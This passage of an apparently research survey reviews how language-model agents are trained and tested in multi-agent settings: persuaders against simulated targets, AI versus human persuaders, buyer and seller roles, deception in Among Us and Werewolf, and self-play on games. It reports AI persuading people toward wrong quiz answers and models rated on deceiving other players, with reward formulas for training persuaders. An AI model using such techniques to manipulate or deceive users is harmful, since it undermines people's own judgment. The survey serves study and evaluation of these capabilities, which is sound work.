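One test paired simulated targets with a deliberately bad persuader that gave no arguments and only repeated on every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, an ordinary language model playing the target changed its belief more in response to this repetition than to arguments from GPT-5. In one example about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the target's belief by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repetition moved it by 0.89. Another simulated target's belief moved by 0.92 when the persuader argued that felons should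 regain the vote, but did not move at all in the matching conversation where the persuader argued against it.

Moore and colleagues built an alternative target that keeps a network of linked beliefs, each with a probability. Software splits every message into arguments, and each argument raises or lowers the probabilities of relevant beliefs. A language model then writes the reply. They ranked six persuaders (the repetitive one and five leading language models) against three kinds of target. The repetitive persuader came second against the ordinary language model, first against a language model with a description of the belief network in its prompt, and last against the new target.

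A developer who trained a persuader against either of the first two targets could end up with one that just repeats itself. It is less clear that the new target behaves like a person. An AI judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary language model's. But when Moore and colleagues used the targets to predict particular people's beliefs, the new target's average error was 0.143, barely lower than the ordinary model's 0.145. The people in the study talked only with GPT-5, so the assumption that repetition would not persuade them is reasonable but untested.

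Averages also hide differences between people. Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people by how their beliefs changed during the conversation. About half hardly moved, with an average shift of 0.04. The others moved by 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. A simulated target that always moved by 0.23 would match the overall average but behave like almost none of these people.

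### A persuader trained on one simulated target

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade the larger Qwen3-14B. The target's instructions gave it a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure, and rules for responding. For example, if the persuader used the same strategy more than twice without progress, the target became permanently resistant to that strategy.

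The persuader earned +3 if the target accepted the proposal, +1 if it accepted on a condition, −1 if it had not decided and −3 if it refused, adjusted by an AI judge's score for strategy. It also earned a smaller reward on each turn. After every reply, the software asked a temporary copy of the target three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question, it subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". If Bₜ is the average of the three results after turn t, the reward for that turn is

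rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the persuader earns 0.2. This rewards it for changing the target's attitude rather than for meeting a target that was already friendly.

The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the rewards for each turn and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no special training. Doubling the weight on those rewards produced a persuader that made the target more receptive, changing its answers to the three questions just as much, but won full acceptance only 30% of the time.

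Liu, Shen and colleagues then replaced the model playing the target and tested the persuader on 60 of the scenarios. It won full acceptance in 45% of them with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, 52% with the original Qwen3-14B and 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna. It also beat every untrained persuader they tested, whichever model played the target. The fall from 52% to 45% is a difference of only four scenarios, so there is little sign that the persuader depended on quirks of Qwen3-14B.

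However, the new targets followed the same rules as the old one. The persuader had learned to start with questions about the target's concerns, then offer a concrete plan and ask for a commitment. This approach suits those rules, since the target is supposed to accept once its concerns are dealt with, though it also sounds like a sensible way to persuade anybody. The experiment shows transfer to new models, but targets with different rules would be a harder test.

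### GAIA and its varied resisters

Training a persuader against many targets can make it less dependent on any one of them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that persuaders trained with a mixture of simulated decision-makers changed beliefs more on held-out data than those trained only with targets that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

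GAIA, a method that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) present in *Battling against Tough Resister*, uses varied targets that also learn. It covers bargaining over prices, talking online haters out of their views and asking for charitable donations. The part that learns is a planner, a small network that picks the next move from a fixed list, such as proposing a price or appealing to emotion. A language model then writes the message. The target, called the resister, has a planner with its own list, which includes stalling and questioning the quality of the item. Training has three steps:

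1. Both planners learn to imitate human dialogues. Saved copies of the resister's planner, some better at this than others, form a pool of opponents.
2. The persuader practices against resisters from the pool in a zero-sum game, and both sides learn by RL.
3. The software trains each planner further while the other stays frozen. If neither can improve its reward by more than a small amount ε, the pair counts as an approximate Nash equilibrium and training stops.

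The third step resembles training an exploiter and has the same limitation. A planner may fail to improve only because its training got stuck. The zero-sum reward also describes bargaining poorly. The persuader gets −1 when it fails to reach its goal, so the resister gets +1 when the talks collapse, whereas a real seller usually wants a sale. This reward may produce tough opponents, but their aims differ from most people's.

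Wang, Tian and colleagues also offer a theorem about variety. Take a set of training resisters and a larger, more diverse set that contains it. Let π₀ be the untrained persuader, π one that has trained on either set, and u(π, μ) the total reward of π against a resister μ. They define the persuader's lower bound as

L(π) = min E[u(π, μ) − u(π₀, μ)]

where the average is over test resisters. The theorem states that L is at least as high after training on the larger set, so adding resisters should never reduce the gain a persuader can count on.

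The proof relies on two premises. The first is that the larger set of resisters has higher entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice of resister is. The second is that the persuader's minimum expected reward is proportional to that entropy, which is almost the same as the conclusion. The proof doesn't take into account how the persuader learns or whether the test resisters resemble the training ones. The first premise can also be false. Two equally likely resisters have an entropy of 1 bit, but adding a third that appears 98% of the time reduces it to about 0.16 bits. The theorem therefore gives no real guarantee, and its conclusion can fail in practice, as it did for the telesales agent that performed worse after training with three customers than with one.

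The experiments are better evidence. They compare GAIA with two earlier ways of training a planner, TRIP, which also uses varied simulated users, and PPDPP. The table shows how often each succeeded:

| Test | GAIA | TRIP | PPDPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with a simulated resister | 69% | 66% | 62% |
| Simulated hater, weak resistance | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| Simulated hater, tough resistance | 49% | 44% | 44% |
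| Bargaining with people | 59% | 54% | 48% |

GAIA's lead is small but grows against tougher resisters. In simulated bargaining, training against a single resister instead of a varied pool lowered GAIA's success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Training against resisters without a planner lowered it by 5.7 points, so opponents' ability to plan and improve seems to have mattered more than their variety.

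### The missing test on people

In the last row of the table, researchers trained a persuader on simulated targets and then tried it on people, which is rarely done. Five people bargained with each of the three agents, and five others read the conversations and decided whether the persuasion had succeeded. Success rates were lower with people than in simulation, by 10 percentage points for GAIA, 12 for TRIP and 14 for PPDPP, but the three agents ranked in the same order.

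The criterion for success changed along with the target. In simulation, a language model checked whether the two sides had made a deal, while people judged success in the human test. Some of the drop may come from the human judges being stricter. The human test also included no untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of training carried over.

No 2026 study appears to have trained a persuader on simulated targets and then measured how much less persuasive it is with people. Moore and colleagues name this as future work, and Liu, Shen and colleagues leave transfer to people as an open question. The size of the drop is therefore unknown for current models.

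### AI against expert human persuaders

Much larger experiments have tested language models on people without first training them on simulated targets. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four, with 6,923 people as targets and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a text conversation with either a human persuader or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten proposals. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The effects, in percentage points relative to a control conversation, were:

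| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Many of the debaters came back for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them.

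In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. This shows that AI can also influence a small real decision, but not that the same method works for both policies and donations, because the researchers had told the models to supply information about the policies in the earlier experiments and to explain what a donation achieves in this one.

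*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) measured persuasive success in a game where people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade, both when it argued for right answers, which raised people's accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it.

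The evidence was more mixed before the newest of these experiments. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, and concluded that language models can be as persuasive as people, but that their success depends strongly on how they are set up and used.

### Other topics, other people

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, AI beat the human persuaders on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. They also divided the targets in 14 ways, such as by age or politics, and AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 overlapping groups. Its lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). No individual human persuader did reliably better than AI.

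This is strong evidence of transfer across the sort of people who take online surveys, but all of them chose to take part, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Experienced salespeople or trusted friends might do better against AI. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The same person can also become harder for AI to persuade. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the model became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training, as a short lesson in how AI works. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by AI were 42% lower than a control group's.

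Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI. It is unclear how much that matters. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people are more critical of arguments when they know or suspect that AI is involved, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

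### A general method or a trick

Repeating a claim persuades some language models but perhaps no other targets. Supplying many relevant facts seems to work much more generally. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) had already found that instructing models to provide information changed political attitudes the most, and that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive.

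The 2026 experiments tested this by limiting how quickly and how much AI could write. The models normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction shows that AI's advantage came from something it could do with any target, but it doesn't prove that the claims alone were responsible, because length, speed and claims all changed together.

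Schoenegger and colleagues' suggestion that models persuade by expressing more conviction than people do has held up less well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead.

The effect of adapting a message to the individual is harder to judge. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). This comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the personal details added.

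Even the method of supplying facts depends on the target. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. So the method might work less well on someone who has time to check the claims, or on a judge who hears a second debater answer them.

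## Swapping the agent's role

Language models that are good at persuading others can still be easy to persuade. Similarly, a negotiator or game player trained in one role might do well in that role and badly in the opposing one.

### Why the two sides of a game differ

In chess, both players have the same pieces and see the same board, so the only difference is who moves first. The roles of buyer and seller differ more. Each knows its own price limit and has to guess the other's, and the first price offered can move the final price towards it. In the bargaining game that Bergemann and colleagues used, the seller always names a price before the buyer replies.

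In hidden-role games, the two sides also have different goals. In Among Us, a few players are secretly Impostors, who try to eliminate the other players, called Crewmates. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Crewmates win by cooperating to finish their tasks or by identifying the Impostors, while Impostors have to deceive to survive. Impostors also know who did the killing, which Crewmates have to work out.

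### Training on one side and testing on the other

A direct test needs three versions of the same model: one trained only as a buyer, one trained only as a seller, and one with no training. All three then sell to the same held-out buyers. If their average scores as sellers are S_buyer, S_seller and S_untrained, the fraction of the training benefit that transfers is

T = (S_buyer − S_untrained) / (S_seller − S_untrained)

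T is 1 if training as a buyer helps a seller as much as training as a seller does. It is 0 if training as a buyer makes no difference, and negative if it does harm. Suppose the scores are:

| Version | Score when buying | Score when selling |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Trained as a buyer | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Trained as a seller | not needed | 0.70 |

The skill of the agent trained as a buyer transferred only partly to selling. Compared with the untrained model, training raised its score by 0.25 when buying and 0.10 when selling. T is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. The trained agent still scores higher when selling than when buying because selling is easier in this game, and even the untrained model scores 0.20 more as a seller.

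A low T may mean that the agent lacks the skills a seller needs, or that it has a bad habit that a little practice would correct. To find out which, researchers could train the buyer as a seller and count how many fewer negotiations it needs than the untrained model to reach the same score.

If the aim is only to find which of two agents is better overall, swapping seats cancels a role's advantage, so no one needs to estimate it. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, do this for language models by having each pair play 20 chess games with each color and every sequence of 100 poker deals from both seats. The averages are fair but hide differences between roles. An agent that is excellent with White and poor with Black can get the same score as one that is decent with both.

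### Five models that bought and sold

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament kept the buyer and seller roles separate. Each of the five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, the buyer's maximum price was at least as high as the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both sides.

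All the buyers faced the same five sellers, and all the sellers faced the same five buyers, so no model had easier opponents than another in the same role. On completed deals, the average buyer captured 37% of the surplus and the average seller 63%. The table gives each model's share and how far it was from the average for that role, in percentage points:

| Model | Share when buying | Difference from average | Share when selling | Difference from average |
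|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | +10 | 77% | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | +8 | 73% | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | −2 | 50% | −13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | −3 | 58% | −5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | −13 | 58% | −5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly the weakest buyer, but it matched GPT-4.1 as a seller, and Bergemann and colleagues call its selling competitive. Its share was 33 points higher when it sold than when it bought. The average model's share was also 26 points higher when selling, so only 7 or 8 points of the difference are particular to Flash, and it was still a below-average seller. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, was the third-best buyer and the worst seller.

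Bergemann and colleagues looked at models bargaining with themselves to isolate the seller's built-in advantage. The seller's share ranged from 52% for DeepSeek-V3 to 70% for Flash. The advantage therefore depends partly on how well each model plays the two sides, so researchers can't measure it with one model and subtract it from another's score.

### Why conceding quickly hurt Flash as a buyer

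Bergemann and colleagues blame Flash's poor results as a buyer on an accommodating style. They measure how much of its remaining room a buyer gives up each round:

c = (next offer − current offer) / (buyer's limit − current offer)

With each new offer, Flash closed an average of 0.67 of the gap between its last offer and its limit, while the other buyers averaged between 0.47 and 0.53. Suppose a buyer has a limit of $100 and has offered $60. At Flash's rate, its next two offers would be about $87 and $96. At o3's rate of 0.47, they would be about $79 and $89. By conceding so quickly, Flash revealed how much it was willing to pay without the seller having to work it out. It still completed only 86% of the possible deals as a buyer, while every other model completed at least 94%.

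As a seller, Flash conceded at a rate of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 of o3, the best seller. Flash also opened at 2.1 times its cost, higher than any seller except o3. Conceding quickly may do less harm to a seller that starts at a high price. If so, the same habit can hurt an agent in one role but matter little in the other.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of five models that differ in many ways. Nobody tested whether Flash's results improved when it conceded more slowly. Bergemann and colleagues also describe Flash as an unaggressive buyer, which fits the data less well. Its first counteroffer cut the seller's price by 37% on average, in the middle of the range for the five models.

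A weakness in one role may also appear only against certain opponents. In the 200 cases where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 2.3% of the time, but as a buyer it paid more than its limit only 0.2% of the time. All of its losing sales were to o3, to which it sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases.

### Whether better liars are better lie detectors

In the game Among Us, Impostors have to deceive the other players, and Crewmates have to detect the deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of a text version with 18 language models, randomly assigning models to the five Crewmate and two Impostor roles in each game. In meetings, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. Each model received an Elo rating for deception, based on its games as an Impostor, and another for detection, based on its games as a Crewmate.

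Models trained with RL on reasoning tasks, such as DeepSeek-R1, were generally much better at deceiving than the others. Smaller models and models without this training detected deception about as well as the leading ones. Most of the reasoning models were still relatively better at deceiving after an adjustment for the average rating in each role. In another 400 games with only two models, the larger, Llama 3.3, did better as the Impostors, and the smaller, Phi-4, did better as the Crewmates.

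This suggests that models can get better at deceiving without getting equally better at detecting deception. But some of the difference may come from team size. Suppose a team is as strong as its average member. Replacing one member with a model 100 points stronger would then raise a team of two Impostors by 50 points and a team of five Crewmates by only 20. Detection ratings would therefore be closer together than deception ratings even if the models differed as much in both abilities. The games between Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 avoid this problem because each side used copies of a single model, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

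Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, so the detection rating partly measures how efficiently a model does its tasks. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the models also differ in size and age. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the game measures how well models can deceive rather than how inclined they are to, since the rules require Impostors to deceive.

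*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes a more direct way to study detection than using wins and losses. It measures how an accusation in Werewolf, another hidden-role game, changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused.

Deceiving and detecting may also share some skills. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites earlier work in which stronger models deceived better because they were more persuasive in discussion. An honest player also has to persuade others to vote for the right suspect. Persuasiveness could therefore carry over between the roles, but it would not help a player work out whom to suspect.

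### Results from Werewolf

In the version of Werewolf that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who kill other players at night. They play against four ordinary Villagers, a Seer, who can investigate players' identities, and a Doctor, who can protect players. A model's overall win rate depends partly on which roles it is assigned. To separate this luck from skill, the researchers estimated a rating for each model in each role from about 31,000 games.

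Google's two Gemini 3 models had positive ratings on both sides of Werewolf, so the same model can be good at deceiving and at playing against deceivers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as the Seer. This may not mean that they are bad at spotting lies, because the Seer has reliable information and the hard part is using it to convince the other players without becoming an obvious target for the werewolves.

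*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester to the game and reports that neither Llama as the Doctor nor GPT-4.1 as the Jester survived in any of ten games. Ten games is a small sample, and survival may be the wrong measure for a Jester, which in most versions of Werewolf wins by getting the other players to vote it out. To compare an agent's skill across roles, researchers need to measure how well it achieves each role's goal.

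Observers were also more suspicious of deceivers who made a polished statement at the end of a round. A fair comparison therefore has to vary the speaking order as well as the role.

### One model playing both sides

Training an agent in both roles is an obvious way to keep it from being better at one than the other, and self-play with a single shared model does this automatically. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *SPIRAL*, using tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides of every game, with a prompt specifying its current role.

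The training algorithm reinforces moves according to their advantage, which is usually the reward minus the average reward. In a zero-sum game, the average reward over both roles is always zero, even if one role is much easier.

Suppose that a win in tic-tac-toe is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. The advantages are then:

| Result | With one shared average | With an average for each role |
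|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.6 |
| First player draws | 0 | −0.4 |
| Second player draws | 0 | +0.4 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.6 |

With a shared average, the model learns nothing from a draw, even though a draw is a good result for the second player and a poor one for the first. The advantages are also 0.4 too high for everything the model writes as the first player and 0.4 too low for everything it writes as the second. These errors apply equally to good and bad moves in the same role, so they cancel out over a very large number of games, but they make the updates from a limited batch noisier.

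Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, they update it and calculate the advantage A:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

A value of α closer to 1 makes the average change more slowly. A model trained without these separate averages went from writing about 2,000 characters of reasoning before its moves to writing almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With separate averages, the model kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters of reasoning, and its score rose.

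The evidence from a similar method is more mixed. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, calculate each role's average within a batch of games. They then compared this with using one average for both roles. A selection of their results gives the agents' normalized scores against strong game-playing programs, first when moving first and then when moving second:

| Training game | Test game | Separate averages | Shared average |
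|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75, 32 | 83, 31 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Leduc poker | 58, 28 | 51, 50 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79, 22 | 75, 20 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | 64, 62 | 36, 22 |

Separate averages helped the agent trained on Kuhn poker in every comparison, and helped it a lot in Leduc poker. With a shared average, the agent trained on tic-tac-toe did better at tic-tac-toe and much better at Leduc poker when moving second. These results are too mixed to support the claim by Yuan and colleagues that separate averages are essential. Their narrower conclusion is that separating the roles matters only when the roles' typical rewards differ. The effect was mild for an agent trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players get the same reward.

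The scores of 75 and 32 in tic-tac-toe do not show that the agent was worse at playing second, because moving second is harder.

### The missing experiment

Few studies have trained an agent in only one role and then tested it in the other. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their model only as a buyer of Amazon products. Bergemann and colleagues also trained models to bargain, but randomly assigned them to buy or sell in each negotiation during RL. The self-play methods train both roles, and the studies of Among Us and Werewolf above mostly compare existing models without training them for either side.

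A strict test could reuse most of the existing setup. The trained buyer would sell the same products to several unfamiliar models, and its results would be compared with those of an untrained copy and a copy trained as a seller. Its opening offers would be especially informative, because a model that had learned to start far from its own limit would ask for a high price as a seller, while one that had only learned to name low numbers would ask for a low price and give away most of the surplus.

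## Testing skill in other games and tasks

An agent that plays both sides of one game well may still play another game badly. Researchers test this by giving a trained agent a new game or a task with no opponent, such as an algebra problem.

Practice at poker might improve two abilities that a language model could use in other tasks. One is general reasoning, such as working through cases and weighing probabilities, which would help with algebra. The other is bluffing, an adversarial skill that would help in a hard negotiation. A higher algebra score is evidence of better reasoning, but it doesn't measure bluffing.

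### Wrestlers in the wind

The early tests used simulated bodies. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2018), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained humanoid robots by self-play to wrestle in a ring. At first they also rewarded the robots for things like standing up, but they phased this out until they rewarded only winning. They then put a wrestler alone in a simulated wind, which it had never experienced and could not sense directly. It stayed on its feet, while a robot trained only to walk fell over immediately.

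Other robots had pushed the wrestler throughout its training, so it had practiced resisting pushes before it faced the wind. A robot that trained alone while the software shoved it at random might have done just as well. This study also produced the sumo wrestler that kept falling over in front of Gleave and colleagues' kneeling attacker, so the wrestlers' balance was not reliable against every opponent.

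Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran a broader test with hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020). Teams of hiders and seekers moved around rooms containing boxes and ramps, and the only important reward was for staying hidden or finding the hiders. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them.

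The researchers then trained these agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first been trained by "curiosity", a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations in the same world. Hide-and-seek training gave a modest advantage over both in three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and moving boxes to marked spots. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting objects that had moved out of sight. They reached the same score at building a shelter around an object, but learned slightly more slowly.

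The shelter result is surprising because the hiders had already learned to build shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect the network had stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse in further training. A language model might do better here, since it reasons in words that apply to many tasks.

### How SPIRAL works

SPIRAL, the self-play method of Liu, Yu and colleagues, repeats four steps:

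1. The software picks tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or the negotiation game and describes the position to the model in text.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The software makes the move and gives the new position to the same model, now prompted to play the other side.
3. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. The algorithm makes everything a player wrote more probable if the player did better than the average for its role, and less probable if it did worse.

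The reward depends only on the game's result, but the algorithm also reinforces the reasoning before each move. If working through the cases wins more games, the model will do it more often, and it may then do the same on mathematics problems.

Training took 400 updates and about 25 hours on eight processors, and it included no mathematics problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues then averaged the models' scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B:

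| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

SPIRAL improved every model and always beat imitation. It helped most with the three base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. Those models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained only 1.4 to 2.

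The choice of games mattered less. Kuhn poker alone took Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, about nine tenths of the gain from all three games.

To find out what had carried over, Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems require them. These counts are consistent with habits spreading from games to mathematics, but they don't show that the effect is specific to games, because many other kinds of training might also teach a model to work case by case.

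### A rerun that lowered a score

SPIRAL reinforces any reasoning that wins, including rules of thumb that are useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favor reasoning that could be useful elsewhere. Their method has GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of games, and changes the advantage A that SPIRAL would use to

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here the first grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract reasoning, such as listing the cases and comparing their expected values, than for "King beats Queen". The second grade, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. For example, if a win has an advantage of 0.6 and its reasoning is graded φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, the new advantage is 0.5.

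When a player loses, the formula has the odd side effect of penalizing abstract reasoning more than a bad rule of thumb. A is negative after a loss, and a φ of 0 removes the penalty.

Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, from three correct answers (10%) to six (20%). It also raised the model's score on AMC-23, an easier competition, from 50% to 60%. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code for comparison, the trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, lower than the untrained model. Liu, Yu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test with SPIRAL.

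AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the fall from 50% to 45% is a difference of two questions. The gap between 45% and the original 61.6% is harder to attribute to chance. Feng and colleagues report about 30 processor-hours of training, compared with roughly 200 in the original study, so the rerun may have stopped too early. Stratagem's results are almost the same as those first reported for SPIRAL: 60% against 61.6% on AMC-23, 76% against 78.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 20% against 19.7% on AIME 2024. Its advantage therefore depends on which SPIRAL run it is compared with.

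### Self-play against an expert opponent

MARSHAL, the method of Yuan and colleagues, adds the cooperative card game Hanabi to tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. It starts from Qwen3-4B, which has already had extensive training in reasoning. The researchers also trained versions against fixed experts: a search program for tic-tac-toe and an exact equilibrium policy for Kuhn poker.

Averaged over moving first and second, the two tic-tac-toe agents got these normalized scores:

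| Test game | Trained by self-play | Trained against the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 54 | 65 |
| Connect Four | 23 | 13 |
| Kuhn poker | 39 | 46 |
| Leduc poker | 43 | 41 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50 | 35 |
| Simple Hanabi | 30 | 12 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent leads to overfitting. The agent trained this way did much worse than the self-play agent at Connect Four and Hanabi, but better at Kuhn poker and about as well at Leduc poker. It had an advantage in the tic-tac-toe test, because the opponent was the program it had trained against. But it also did slightly better against a version of that program that searched ten times as much, averaging −0.27 a game compared with the self-play agent's −0.33, where a loss counts as −1.

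The poker agent trained against the equilibrium policy scored zero in all five other games and lost every game of tic-tac-toe. Hanabi has no opponent, so a score of zero there suggests that the model had stopped writing moves the software could read, which counts as an immediate loss. If so, the result shows that narrow training can break a model's output, but it provides little evidence about strategy.

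MARSHAL's main agent, trained on all three games, averaged 62.8 on seven tests of mathematics and knowledge, up from 60.7 before training. About 85% of this small gain came from one multiple-choice algebra test, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. Before training, the model scored over 80 on the same test when it worked in a group with copies of itself. Its low score when working alone may therefore have been due more to how it presented its answers, or to running out of space, than to weak algebra.

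### GameSmith and its controls

Neither SPIRAL nor MARSHAL shows whether a model would have gained as much from practice on something other than games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this.

The researchers had GPT-5 invent new two-player zero-sum games within three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. In one betting game, for example, each player's cards are added up and the sum is divided by a set number, and the player with the higher remainder wins. A second language model wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected games where the two versions gave different results. This produced 26 new games, in addition to SPIRAL's three.

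Training had two stages. The small model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B, which had played the games against itself. It then played against itself and learned by RL. Li and colleagues also trained copies on three other kinds of material from the same teacher:

- its play in SPIRAL's three games
- its correct solutions to problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics
- its moves in the new games with all the reasoning deleted

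The average scores on 13 reasoning tests were:

| Starting model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

The first model gained 19.4 points in all. Imitating the same teacher on non-game problems gave 15.3 points, or 79% of that gain. The new games gave 1.7 points more than the non-game problems, and self-play added the remaining 2.4.

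The 1.7 points understate how much reasoning the games taught the model, since a model trained only on games gained 17. But a developer could have got most of the gain without any games. With Mistral-Nemo, training on the non-game problems worked better than both stages of game training together.

The new games did have one practical advantage over the non-game problems, which was that they needed no known answers. The non-game problems came from eight existing datasets with known answers, and 43% of the solutions were in competition mathematics. Training on the games still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 45.7, compared with 40.6 for the non-game problems. Li and colleagues point out that many of the betting and trading games require arithmetic, so these games are closer to mathematics than tic-tac-toe is.

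### How much is left for competition

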